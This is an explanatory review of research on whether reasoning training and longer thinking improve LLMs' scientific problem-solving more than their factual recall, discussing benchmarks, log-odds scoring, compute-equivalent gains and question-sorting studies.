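# How reasoning training and test-time compute affect scientific recall and scientific problem-solving

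## What recall and reasoning mean in a science question

A large language model generates text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing and stored in its parameters. Until late 2024, most such models began their answers almost immediately. A reasoning model first writes out long working, sometimes thousands of tokens, and then answers. OpenAI introduced o1, which made the method widely known, in September 2024, and the other large developers soon had reasoning models of their own.

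Reasoning models did better than their predecessors on science tests, but the improvement varied widely between tests. The usual account is that they gain a lot on problems with several steps and little on questions that ask for a stored fact. This seems almost obvious, since reasoning cannot produce the name of an enzyme that never appeared in the training text. The first of two questions here is whether this account is true, and some experiments appear to contradict it.

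The second question is how uneven gains would affect forecasts of hazardous capability, especially of when a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If problem-solving can improve without new domain knowledge, a model could become more dangerous while its score on a test of biological facts hardly changes. But if missing knowledge is what holds would-be attackers back, a large gain on a reasoning benchmark would overstate the danger.

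### Reasoning models and test-time compute

A conventional model can also show its steps if the user asks for them, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model differs because it goes through an additional training stage, usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed (often by checking only the final answer), and training adjusts the parameters to make the kind of working that earned rewards more likely. Nobody has to write out the working by hand. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one failed.

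A cheaper route is to train a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. "Reasoning training" covers both routes, but their effects on recall can differ. A worked solution to a chemistry problem contains chemistry, so imitating it can pass on facts along with method, whereas a reward for a correct final answer carries much less factual information.

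Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, rather than during training. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model think for longer. "Thinking" is the standard name for the text a model writes before its final answer. Developers let users control the amount of thinking in two ways. An effort setting is a general instruction about how much to think. OpenAI offers levels that run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. A token budget caps the length of the thinking, though the model may stop well short of the cap. Anthropic has offered both at once, and its effort setting also controls the length of the final answer and the use of tools.

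These controls are hard to use in a clean experiment. At medium effort, Claude may skip thinking on simple queries, according to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*. A one-line factual question looks like a simple query, so a flat score on factual questions could mean either that thinking doesn't help or that the model did hardly any. Claude Fable 5.1 can't be tested with thinking off, because thinking is always on and a request to disable it returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The change from low to high effort also differs between models. When Li and colleagues compared the two settings, they used OpenAI's own labels for OpenAI's models, but for Google's and Anthropic's models they defined "low" as a budget of 1,024 tokens and "high" as no limit. From low to high, the cost per question rose 3.3-fold for OpenAI's o3 and 11.7-fold for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

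Another way to add compute is repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times and some procedure picks one answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI found that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It doesn't measure whether anyone could identify that answer, which can matter a great deal. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. The competition's grader determined which of those submissions counted. A model has no such grader when it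 answers a factual question closed-book, meaning from its own parameters without search or documents.

### A calculation and a symmetry question

Li and colleagues built SciReas, a suite of questions drawn from ten existing science benchmarks. Two examples in their paper illustrate the difference between recall and reasoning. One is a calculation about potassium chlorate, a salt that gives off oxygen when heated, and the other is a multiple-choice question about molecular symmetry.

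A reasoning-heavy item still requires several dependent steps when all the relevant facts are at hand. A simple example, with figures chosen only for illustration, is finding the mass of oxygen released when 12.26 grams of potassium chlorate decomposes completely. *Potassium chlorate Composition*, a worksheet from California State University, Sacramento, gives the molar masses as 122.6 grams per mole for the salt and 32.0 grams per mole for oxygen gas, and each mole of salt yields 1.5 moles of oxygen. The sample is therefore 0.100 mole and releases 0.150 mole of oxygen, which weighs 4.80 grams. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an error in the first makes the rest wrong.

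In the symmetry question, by contrast, the solver recalls a fact about each option and eliminates those that don't fit. Someone who remembers that water belongs to the symmetry class chemists label C2v, and ammonia to C3v, has almost nothing left to work out. The question is therefore recall-heavy, meaning that it is nearly solved once the solver retrieves a stored fact or, in this case, a few separate facts.

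Strictly, though, whether a question tests recall or reasoning also depends on who is answering it. A chemist who has forgotten ammonia's symmetry class can work it out from the molecule's shape, by finding the axis of threefold rotation and then the mirror planes, which takes some reasoning. A model that met the potassium chlorate problem and its answer in training may just reproduce the answer. Li and colleagues raise this second case as an objection to studies that sort questions with a separate classifier, since the classifier has no access to what the tested model has memorised.

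Most science questions lie somewhere between the two examples. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish retrieval from reasoning by how much a solver must transform information to reach the answer. Retrieval needs little or no transformation, while reasoning derives something new by inference, calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. They treat the two as ends of a continuum because, they argue, most tasks require both.

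Li and colleagues reproduce a biology question from the benchmark GPQA that requires both recall and reasoning. It describes a therapy for a progressive wasting disease, in which a short synthetic molecule covers one site on the RNA copy of a faulty gene so that the cell's splicing machinery skips the damaged segment and joins its neighbours. The solver must pick which of four structures plays no part in this process. That requires knowing what the structures are, including a lariat (the loop of RNA that splicing cuts out) and an R-loop (a hybrid of RNA and DNA), and then following the therapy through to see that all of them except the R-loop would appear.

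### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A model can get such a question wrong because its parameters never stored the fact. Perhaps the fact was rare in the training text, or the model was too small to hold it.

A model may also have stored a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on, whether or not it can answer a direct question about it.

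Third, the model may retrieve the fact and then misuse it. The splicing question makes this mistake easy. One statement that Li and colleagues extracted from a small model's working was that lariats are absent when something inhibits the splicing machinery. That is reasonable as a general statement, but the therapy blocks only one site. The machinery still joins the segments on either side of the skipped segment, and the lariat it cuts out now contains that segment. Anyone who applies the general statement here will wrongly choose the lariat.

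How common each reason is depends on the test and the model. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) give a rough estimate from before reasoning models. They examined 120 wrong answers by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading conventional model, and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing domain knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. The 35% is hard to interpret because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or failed to retrieve it.

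That ambiguity is central to the usual account. Reasoning training should help when a model misuses facts, but should do little when the model never stored them, unless it can infer them from others. It may or may not help with facts that are stored but hard to reach. If such facts are common, and if writing out related material helps the model recall them, reasoning training could raise scores on pure recall without adding any facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that thinking does help on questions about a single fact, so this is plausible.

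### The general tests

Much of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. One of them, GPQA Diamond, has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), both expert reviewers answered these questions correctly, while most of the skilled non-experts got them wrong even though they could search the web.

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, most with ten answer options, in 14 subjects from physics to law. Wang and colleagues built it from an older, mostly factual test called MMLU by removing easy questions and adding ones that take several steps to solve.

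SimpleQA comes closest to testing recall alone. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and a grading scheme that separates "incorrect" from "not attempted". The questions also cover topics such as television and video games, so SimpleQA is only partly a science test. The question-writers mostly kept questions that one of two older OpenAI models had got wrong.

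LAB-Bench tests practical biology research, with questions on cloning, laboratory protocols, genetic sequences, figures, tables and databases. Li and colleagues use only the first three kinds, which need no images or outside documents, so their LAB-Bench scores cover only part of the test. Humanity's Last Exam contains thousands of very hard questions across many academic subjects, some testing obscure facts and others posing long problems.

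GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP classic benchmarks*. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new releases, and its archived *GPQA Diamond* page gives a top score of 95.45% as of 1 September 2026. The test is still useful for comparing models from 2024 and 2025, but near the top of the scale it is unclear what would count as a "larger gain".

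### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose reasoning training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 70% on reasoning-heavy questions and from 90% to 96% on recall-heavy ones. The gain on reasoning-heavy questions is more than three times as large in percentage points, but the error rate falls by a larger fraction on recall-heavy questions (60%, compared with 40%).

Log-odds are one way to allow for this. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

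$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rise from 50% to 70% increases the log-odds by 0.85, from 0 to 0.85. A rise from 90% to 96% increases them by 0.98, from 2.20 to 3.18. The recall-heavy items, which rose from 90% to 96%, therefore gained more on this scale.

The reversal also appears in real data. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at low and high effort on reduced versions of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a broad graduate-level test. The last two rows of the table convert their scores.

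| Case | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reasoning-heavy set | 50% | 70% | 20 | 0.85 |
| Invented recall-heavy set | 90% | 96% | 6 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 on SuperGPQA subset | 58.6% | 62.4% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro subset | 86.5% | 88.6% | 2.1 | 0.19 |

The gap between 0.16 and 0.19 in the last two rows is well within chance, since the MMLU-Pro subset has 1,400 questions and 2.1 points is about 29 of them. The rows therefore don't show that GPT-5 gained more on MMLU-Pro. Judged by points alone, though, it would seem to have gained clearly more on SuperGPQA.

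Percentage points are the right scale for measuring how many more questions a model now gets right. Log-odds come closer to measuring a change in underlying ability. In the Rasch model, the simplest model in test theory, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the solver's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a given increase in ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on every question. Real tests mix easy and hard questions and fit this model only roughly. Guessing distorts both scales, because a language model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-option test but close to zero on SimpleQA.

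The top of the scale also matters for hazardous capability, because in a long procedure the last few points on a saturated test may matter more than a larger gain lower down. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, each with the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 50% to 70% raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.1% to 3%. Raising it from 90% to 96% raises the chance of completing the task from 35% to 66%. Real laboratory work is less uniform, and people can repeat a failed step.

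## Comparisons of released reasoning models with conventional models

OpenAI published the first comparison of this kind in September 2024, when it announced o1 and compared its scores with GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, o1 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and GPT-4o answered 50.6% correctly. Both models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because OpenAI broke the science score down by subject. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's scores to log-odds.

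| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 2.17 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 0.34 |
| GPQA Diamond, all | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 | 1.20 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 0.30 |

OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute, so the table mixes the effect of reasoning training with that of longer thinking. Sampling 64 answers from GPT-4o and taking the most common one raised its score only to 56.1%, which closed about a fifth of the gap with o1.

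### Physics, chemistry and biology

If the usual account is right, the subjects that need the most derivation should gain the most, and the order in the table is consistent with this. A hard physics question typically requires deriving a quantity from a few general laws. Organic chemistry questions can also take many steps, but each step depends on knowing what a particular reagent does. Biology questions tend to depend on the details of one system, as the splicing question did.

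Starting scores don't explain which subjects gained most. Physics and biology began about two points apart and ended almost 24 points apart. Chemistry started with the lowest score but gained less than physics.

The biology figure is weak evidence, however, because it comes from very few questions. OpenAI's majority-vote scores in biology were 63.2% for GPT-4o, 73.7% for o1-preview (an early version of o1) and 68.4% for o1, which correspond to 12, 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19. The same arithmetic gives 86 questions in physics and 93 in chemistry, which brings the total to the test's 198. The gain of 7.6 points in biology therefore amounts to about one and a half questions, and three more correct answers would have made it almost as large as the gain in chemistry. The gap between physics and chemistry is more reliable, but the ranking of subjects by how much derivation they need is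 still an impression, since OpenAI didn't sort the individual questions.

On MMLU, which is mostly factual, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects. This is some evidence that reasoning models are better at recall, but the overall score rose only slightly, some of the subjects are mathematical, and a model can win a subject by a single question.

The exact size of o1's gain on MMLU is uncertain, because OpenAI's appendix lists a higher score for o1-preview (92.3%) than for the finished o1 (90.8%), and the two figures may be swapped. The same appendix lists majority-voting scores on GPQA Diamond of 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1, but o1's subject scores add up to 155 of 198 questions, which is 78.3%. If the MMLU figures are swapped too, o1 gained 4.3 points, or 0.49 in log-odds, which is still far less than it gained on GPQA Diamond by either measure.

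### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 27 points on one test and 3 on another is hard to interpret without knowing how hard those points are to get. In 2025, Epoch AI proposed measuring such gains by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. It calculated this "compute-equivalent gain" as follows:

1. Take a family of conventional models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve to their scores on one benchmark against the compute that went into pre-training (the long first stage of training, on general text).
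2. Pair a reasoning model with the conventional model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
3. Find the place on the curve where the score equals the reasoning model's, and read off the compute.
4. Divide that figure by the conventional model's own compute.

If *f* is the fitted curve, *s* the reasoning model's score and *C* the conventional model's pre-training compute, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}.$$

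Epoch estimated that OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4o with about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their conventional counterparts. Epoch made similar estimates for several OpenAI models on two mathematics benchmarks, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimated multipliers ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, the gain on a mock version of the AIME competition was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

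Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, so Epoch could separate the effects of reasoning training and test-time compute. Epoch estimated the first from the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet when thinking was off, and the second from the further gain when thinking was turned on. The two effects were roughly equal. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

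Epoch's calculation does not cleanly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of test-time compute. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking only as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the calculation would count any other upgrade, including newer training data, as reasoning training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training may come from the additional test-time compute.

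Epoch's fitted curve attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, although those models also had better pre-training methods. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and underestimates the compute needed to match o1. Correcting for this would raise the estimated gain.

More pre-training gives a model more facts and makes it better at using them, so both increase along Epoch's curve. A reasoning model can reach the same GPQA score with fewer facts if it reasons better, so o1's score does not show that it knows as much as a GPT-4o trained with nine times the compute. The ninefold estimate applies only to GPQA, and the same calculation on a closed-book test of facts could give a multiplier close to 1.

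Epoch also compared matched reasoning and conventional models on every benchmark in its collection for which it had scores from both. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the rest. The two examples that Epoch discusses from the 10% are a creative-writing test and GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. Neither is clearly a test of recall, so they give little support to the usual account. GeoBench does draw on knowledge of what places look like, but Epoch suspects that the models' limited vision is part of the difficulty.

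Epoch's tentative explanation is that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and that developers have worked hardest on those tasks. One exception is AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, on which o1 and two versions of the small reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a conventional model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute. Ease of checking also cannot explain a difference between recall and reasoning, because a date or a chemical name is at least as easy to check as the answer to an AIME problem.

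### Closed-book recall in small models

Measuring what reasoning models know requires questions that reasoning does little to help answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics. The topics are grouped into six domains, including health and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. In a typical science question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A model that hasn't stored the answer, 24.8, is unlikely to be able to derive it.

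Models answer without tools, and their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. Correct answers don't appear in it. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give the right one. A third measure, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones.

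At the test's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of the whole test.

Small reasoning models, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, show the separation between problem-solving and recall most clearly. Jackson and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. But its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was similar to the 16% of Anthropic's small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku. The two most accurate models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, reached 39%.

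Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from Meta with more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, had the opposite profile. It scores below current models on most general tests, yet it beat gpt-oss-120b and several other reasoning models on the Omniscience Index. Jackson and colleagues put Llama among the models with relatively low accuracy and low hallucination rates, so its good index came largely from declining questions it couldn't answer, and it may not have known many more facts than the models it beat.

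In a comparison across many models, accuracy rose clearly with size among those with downloadable parameters, while the hallucination rate did not fall consistently. This is consistent with the idea that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, and that reasoning training improves a small model's problem-solving without removing that limit. However, larger models also tend to be trained on more text, so their higher accuracy may not be due to parameters alone.

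### Recall and guessing in 2026

Leading models now recall far more than when the test launched. The best accuracy on the original questions rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis, and later to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *AA-Omniscience* page.

The company then replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, dropping old questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version with 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new questions lowered most models' net scores (formerly the Omniscience Index), so the high figure is not due to an easier test.

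All the record-holders since launch are reasoning models, but this doesn't show that reasoning training is the cause, because each new model can also have a larger or better pre-trained base. Comparing effort settings within a model provides a partial check, since they change the amount of thinking but not the parameters. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% at its "high" setting, 78% at the next one up and 79% at "max". This two-point gain is small compared with the rise from 39% to 67% in less than a year, but the check doesn't measure the effect of going from no thinking to some, which might matter more.

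The way Artificial Analysis chose its questions may also have contributed. Jackson and colleagues tested each candidate question on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. Questions that 2025 models happened to miss will, on average, be somewhat easier for later models that played no part in the selection.

Accuracy has risen across the leading models, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was only 4 points higher, so guessing can fall sharply while knowledge changes little. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate instead rose by 14 points to 50%, although its overall AA-Omniscience score was 7 points above its predecessor's, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude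 Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported. On the revised test, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have rates of 4%.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a conventional model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, and almost never gives a wrong answer. A model can also have a high rate while making few errors. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Those errors make up about 57% of the questions it failed to get right, which is its hallucination rate.

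Guessing also complicates comparisons of recall between reasoning and conventional models. If reasoning training makes a model more willing to answer, correct guesses can raise its accuracy on a factual test by a few points even though it has neither stored nor retrieved anything new. A small gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better recall unless the hallucination rate is reported with it.

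### Base models, contamination and ceilings

A fair test of reasoning training would compare two copies of the same pre-trained model, only one of which had been trained to reason. Comparisons of released models only approximate this. GPT-4o is the likely predecessor of o1, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI may have built the later o3 on GPT-4.1. Similar doubts apply to the pairing of o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini, which researchers have compared on the matched problems of IsoSci. If the reasoning model has a newer base, its training data may include facts missing from the conventional model's data, and the comparison will then overstate how much reasoning training improves recall.

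Comparisons can also understate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek trained its conventional model V3 partly on the output of an early version of its reasoning model R1, so V3 had already picked up some reasoning training by imitation. A model whose thinking is always on, like Claude Fable 5.1, has no conventional version to compare it with.

Contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers appear in the training data, can turn a reasoning-heavy item into a recall-heavy one. GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions are more likely to be in the training data of newer models, which are usually the reasoning models.

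Artificial Analysis guards against contamination by keeping most of its questions private. In October 2026, when it launched the revised test, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The public questions were new at the time, so the agreement mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If models start doing noticeably better on the public set, contamination will be the likely reason.

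The saturation of GPQA Diamond also distorts comparisons between subjects. In physics, o1 had already scored 92.8% in 2024, so any large improvement since then has had to come from chemistry and biology, regardless of which subjects reasoning training helps most. Compute-equivalent gains also become unreliable at high scores, where Epoch's curve flattens. On a standard S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, going from 95% to 96% takes about six times as large an increase in the logarithm of compute as going from 50% to 51%.

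Safety filters have recently complicated comparisons further, especially in biology and chemistry. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions, and an optional setting passes these to the older Claude Opus 4.8. With that setting on, Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Counting the refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the test. The effect on recall scores is smaller, since Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June.

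The choice of benchmark tasks is also biased. Test designers prefer questions with short, definite answers because these are easy to grade, and developers can train models on similar questions for the same reason. Epoch AI acknowledges that this favours reasoning models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would share the bias. Gains on GPQA Diamond may be weak evidence of improvement on scientific work that has no answer key, such as deciding why a cell culture has died or whether a surprising result is worth pursuing.

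## Studies that sort questions by how much reasoning they need

Ranking physics, chemistry and biology by how much derivation they need is a matter of impression. A better test sorts the questions first, then measures the gains on recall-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions separately. Researchers have sorted questions in three ways:

- **Human labels.** An expert reads each question, or (more often) researchers label a whole benchmark by what it mainly tests. This is easy to check, but few benchmarks contain only one type of question.
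- **A trained classifier.** A small model learns from questions that experts have labelled, then labels thousands more. Every question gets its own label, though some are wrong.
- **Model behaviour.** If a model fails a question after brief thinking and solves it after longer thinking, researchers count the question as reasoning-heavy. This takes account of what the model already knows, which a classifier can't do. But it selects questions because extra thinking helped, so it can't show by itself that extra thinking helps most on reasoning-heavy questions.

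Another option is to score the answers instead of sorting the questions. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) proposes two scores for each step of a model's reasoning, one for whether its facts match outside sources and one for how much it reduces uncertainty about the final answer. A true but irrelevant fact scores high on the first and low on the second. However, these scores describe one model's answer, so comparing gains by question type still requires labels for the questions.

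### A classifier for medical questions

In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy ones. One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes blind staggers, a form of poisoning in livestock. A reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and has sweating, wheezing and contracted pupils. The solver has to work out that this looks like pesticide poisoning before choosing a treatment.

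Thapa and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to classify questions as reasoning or knowledge. The training labels came from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark with 1,861 questions marked as reasoning and 589 marked as knowledge. On 100 held-out questions, half of each type, the classifier matched the benchmark's label 81% of the time, and medically trained annotators matched it 79% of the time. The classifier therefore did about as well as people, but people often disagree about which questions need reasoning. On 100 questions from the other benchmarks, the classifier agreed with annotators 85% of the time.

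The classifier may rely heavily on question length. A rule that used only the number of words in a question reached 72% accuracy on the held-out set. Guessing would reach 50%, so word count alone gives about 70% of the classifier's improvement over chance. Questions with long patient histories tend to need more inference, but they can also ask for a simple fact.

Overall, the classifier marked 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. That figure depends on the classifier's error rate and on the cut-off, which Thapa and colleagues set at a predicted probability of 0.75. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, as the 85% agreement suggests, the true share is about 38%. Even so, most questions in these benchmarks mainly test factual recall, although developers use several of the benchmarks to test medical reasoning.

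The table gives the accuracy of five general-purpose models on each group. GPT-4o is the only conventional model among them.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.9% | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 53.6% | 14.6 |

OpenAI's o4-mini beat GPT-4o by 10.4 points on reasoning-heavy questions and by 4.0 points on knowledge-heavy ones. The gain is also larger on reasoning-heavy questions when measured in log-odds (0.45 versus 0.21), so the difference doesn't come from the choice of scale. Mislabeled questions probably make the difference look smaller than it is, because they mix the two groups. If 15% of the labels in each group were wrong, and the errors were unrelated to the size of the gain, the underlying gains would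 be about 12 and 3 points.

Alibaba's two Qwen models don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-235B scored almost the same as GPT-4o on both groups, and QwQ-32B scored about five points lower on both. The difference between QwQ-32B's two scores was therefore nearly identical to GPT-4o's, though it should have been smaller if reasoning training mainly helped with reasoning-heavy questions. QwQ-32B may know less medicine, which would lower both scores. All of these comparisons are between models built on different base models, so they are weak evidence about reasoning training itself.

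Thapa and colleagues also ran experiments on one small conventional model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the first result contradicts the usual account. Prompting the model to reason step by step instead of answering directly raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions, but only from 36.0% to 40.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. The gain on knowledge-heavy questions is also larger in log-odds (0.34 against 0.20), and the paper's confidence intervals suggest this result is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps many of the reasoning-heavy questions were too hard for such a small model with either prompt. Writing out related material may also have helped it recall facts.

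They then trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to a set of medical questions called m23k. Its scores rose to 60.5% on knowledge-heavy questions and 47.1% on reasoning-heavy ones. Whether this supports the usual account depends on the baseline:

| Compared with Llama 3.1 8B when it | Gain, knowledge-heavy | Gain, reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| answers directly | 12.1 points | 11.1 points |
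| reasons step by step when prompted | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| has trained on the m23k answers without the working | 8.0 points | 8.8 points |

Only the comparison with step-by-step prompting shows a clearly larger gain on reasoning-heavy questions. This comparison also best isolates the effect of training, because the model writes out its reasoning both before and after training.

An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), reports the effect of adding reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard questions that the classifier had marked as reasoning-heavy. The knowledge-heavy score rose by 3.1 points and the reasoning-heavy score by 1.9. For HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model of the same size, reinforcement learning raised the knowledge-heavy score by 0.3 points and the reasoning-heavy score by 2.7. Each score has a margin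 of error of 1 to 1.5 points, so neither experiment reliably shows which score rose more.

The 3.1-point rise on knowledge-heavy questions seems real, which is surprising because the model was trained only on reasoning-heavy questions. Thapa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model to drop irrelevant or inaccurate lines of thought. Better recall could also explain the rise. The training questions came from collections of medical exam questions, two of which (MedQA and MedMCQA) were among the test benchmarks, so the model may also have picked up some relevant facts or become more familiar with the format.

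### Labels for whole benchmarks

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues sorted 24 benchmarks by whether they mainly test knowledge or reasoning. They classed eight as knowledge benchmarks, including school science, medical entrance exams and music trivia. They classed the other 16 as reasoning benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and several tests of mathematics and common sense. They then ran 16 open-weight models with standard prompts and then with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

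Step-by-step prompting raised the average reasoning score of 14 of the 16 models, with a median change of 3.6 points (p = 0.008). It raised the average knowledge score of nine models, with a median change of 0.1 points (p = 0.597). This matches the usual account, but the evidence is mostly about prompting conventional models, not about reasoning training. The high p-value doesn't show that prompting has no effect on knowledge scores, and Wang and colleagues didn't directly test whether the effects on reasoning and knowledge differ.

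Labelling whole benchmarks also makes the classification of some questions doubtful. Wang and colleagues count the medical benchmark MedMCQA as a knowledge benchmark, although they describe it as a test of complex reasoning, and Thapa and colleagues took some of their reasoning-heavy training questions from it. Wang and colleagues count GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as reasoning benchmarks, although they acknowledge that both require a lot of specialist knowledge.

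Wang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the models. For four multiple-choice benchmarks, they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before it had written anything. If the classifier succeeds, the model has in some sense already found the answer, and writing out steps should add little. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat a baseline of always choosing the most common option by 69 points on SciQ (a set of school science questions), 22 on the biomedical test BioMixQA, 18 on a logic test and 11 on a mathematics test. In two other models, the results for logic and mathematics stayed close to the baseline.

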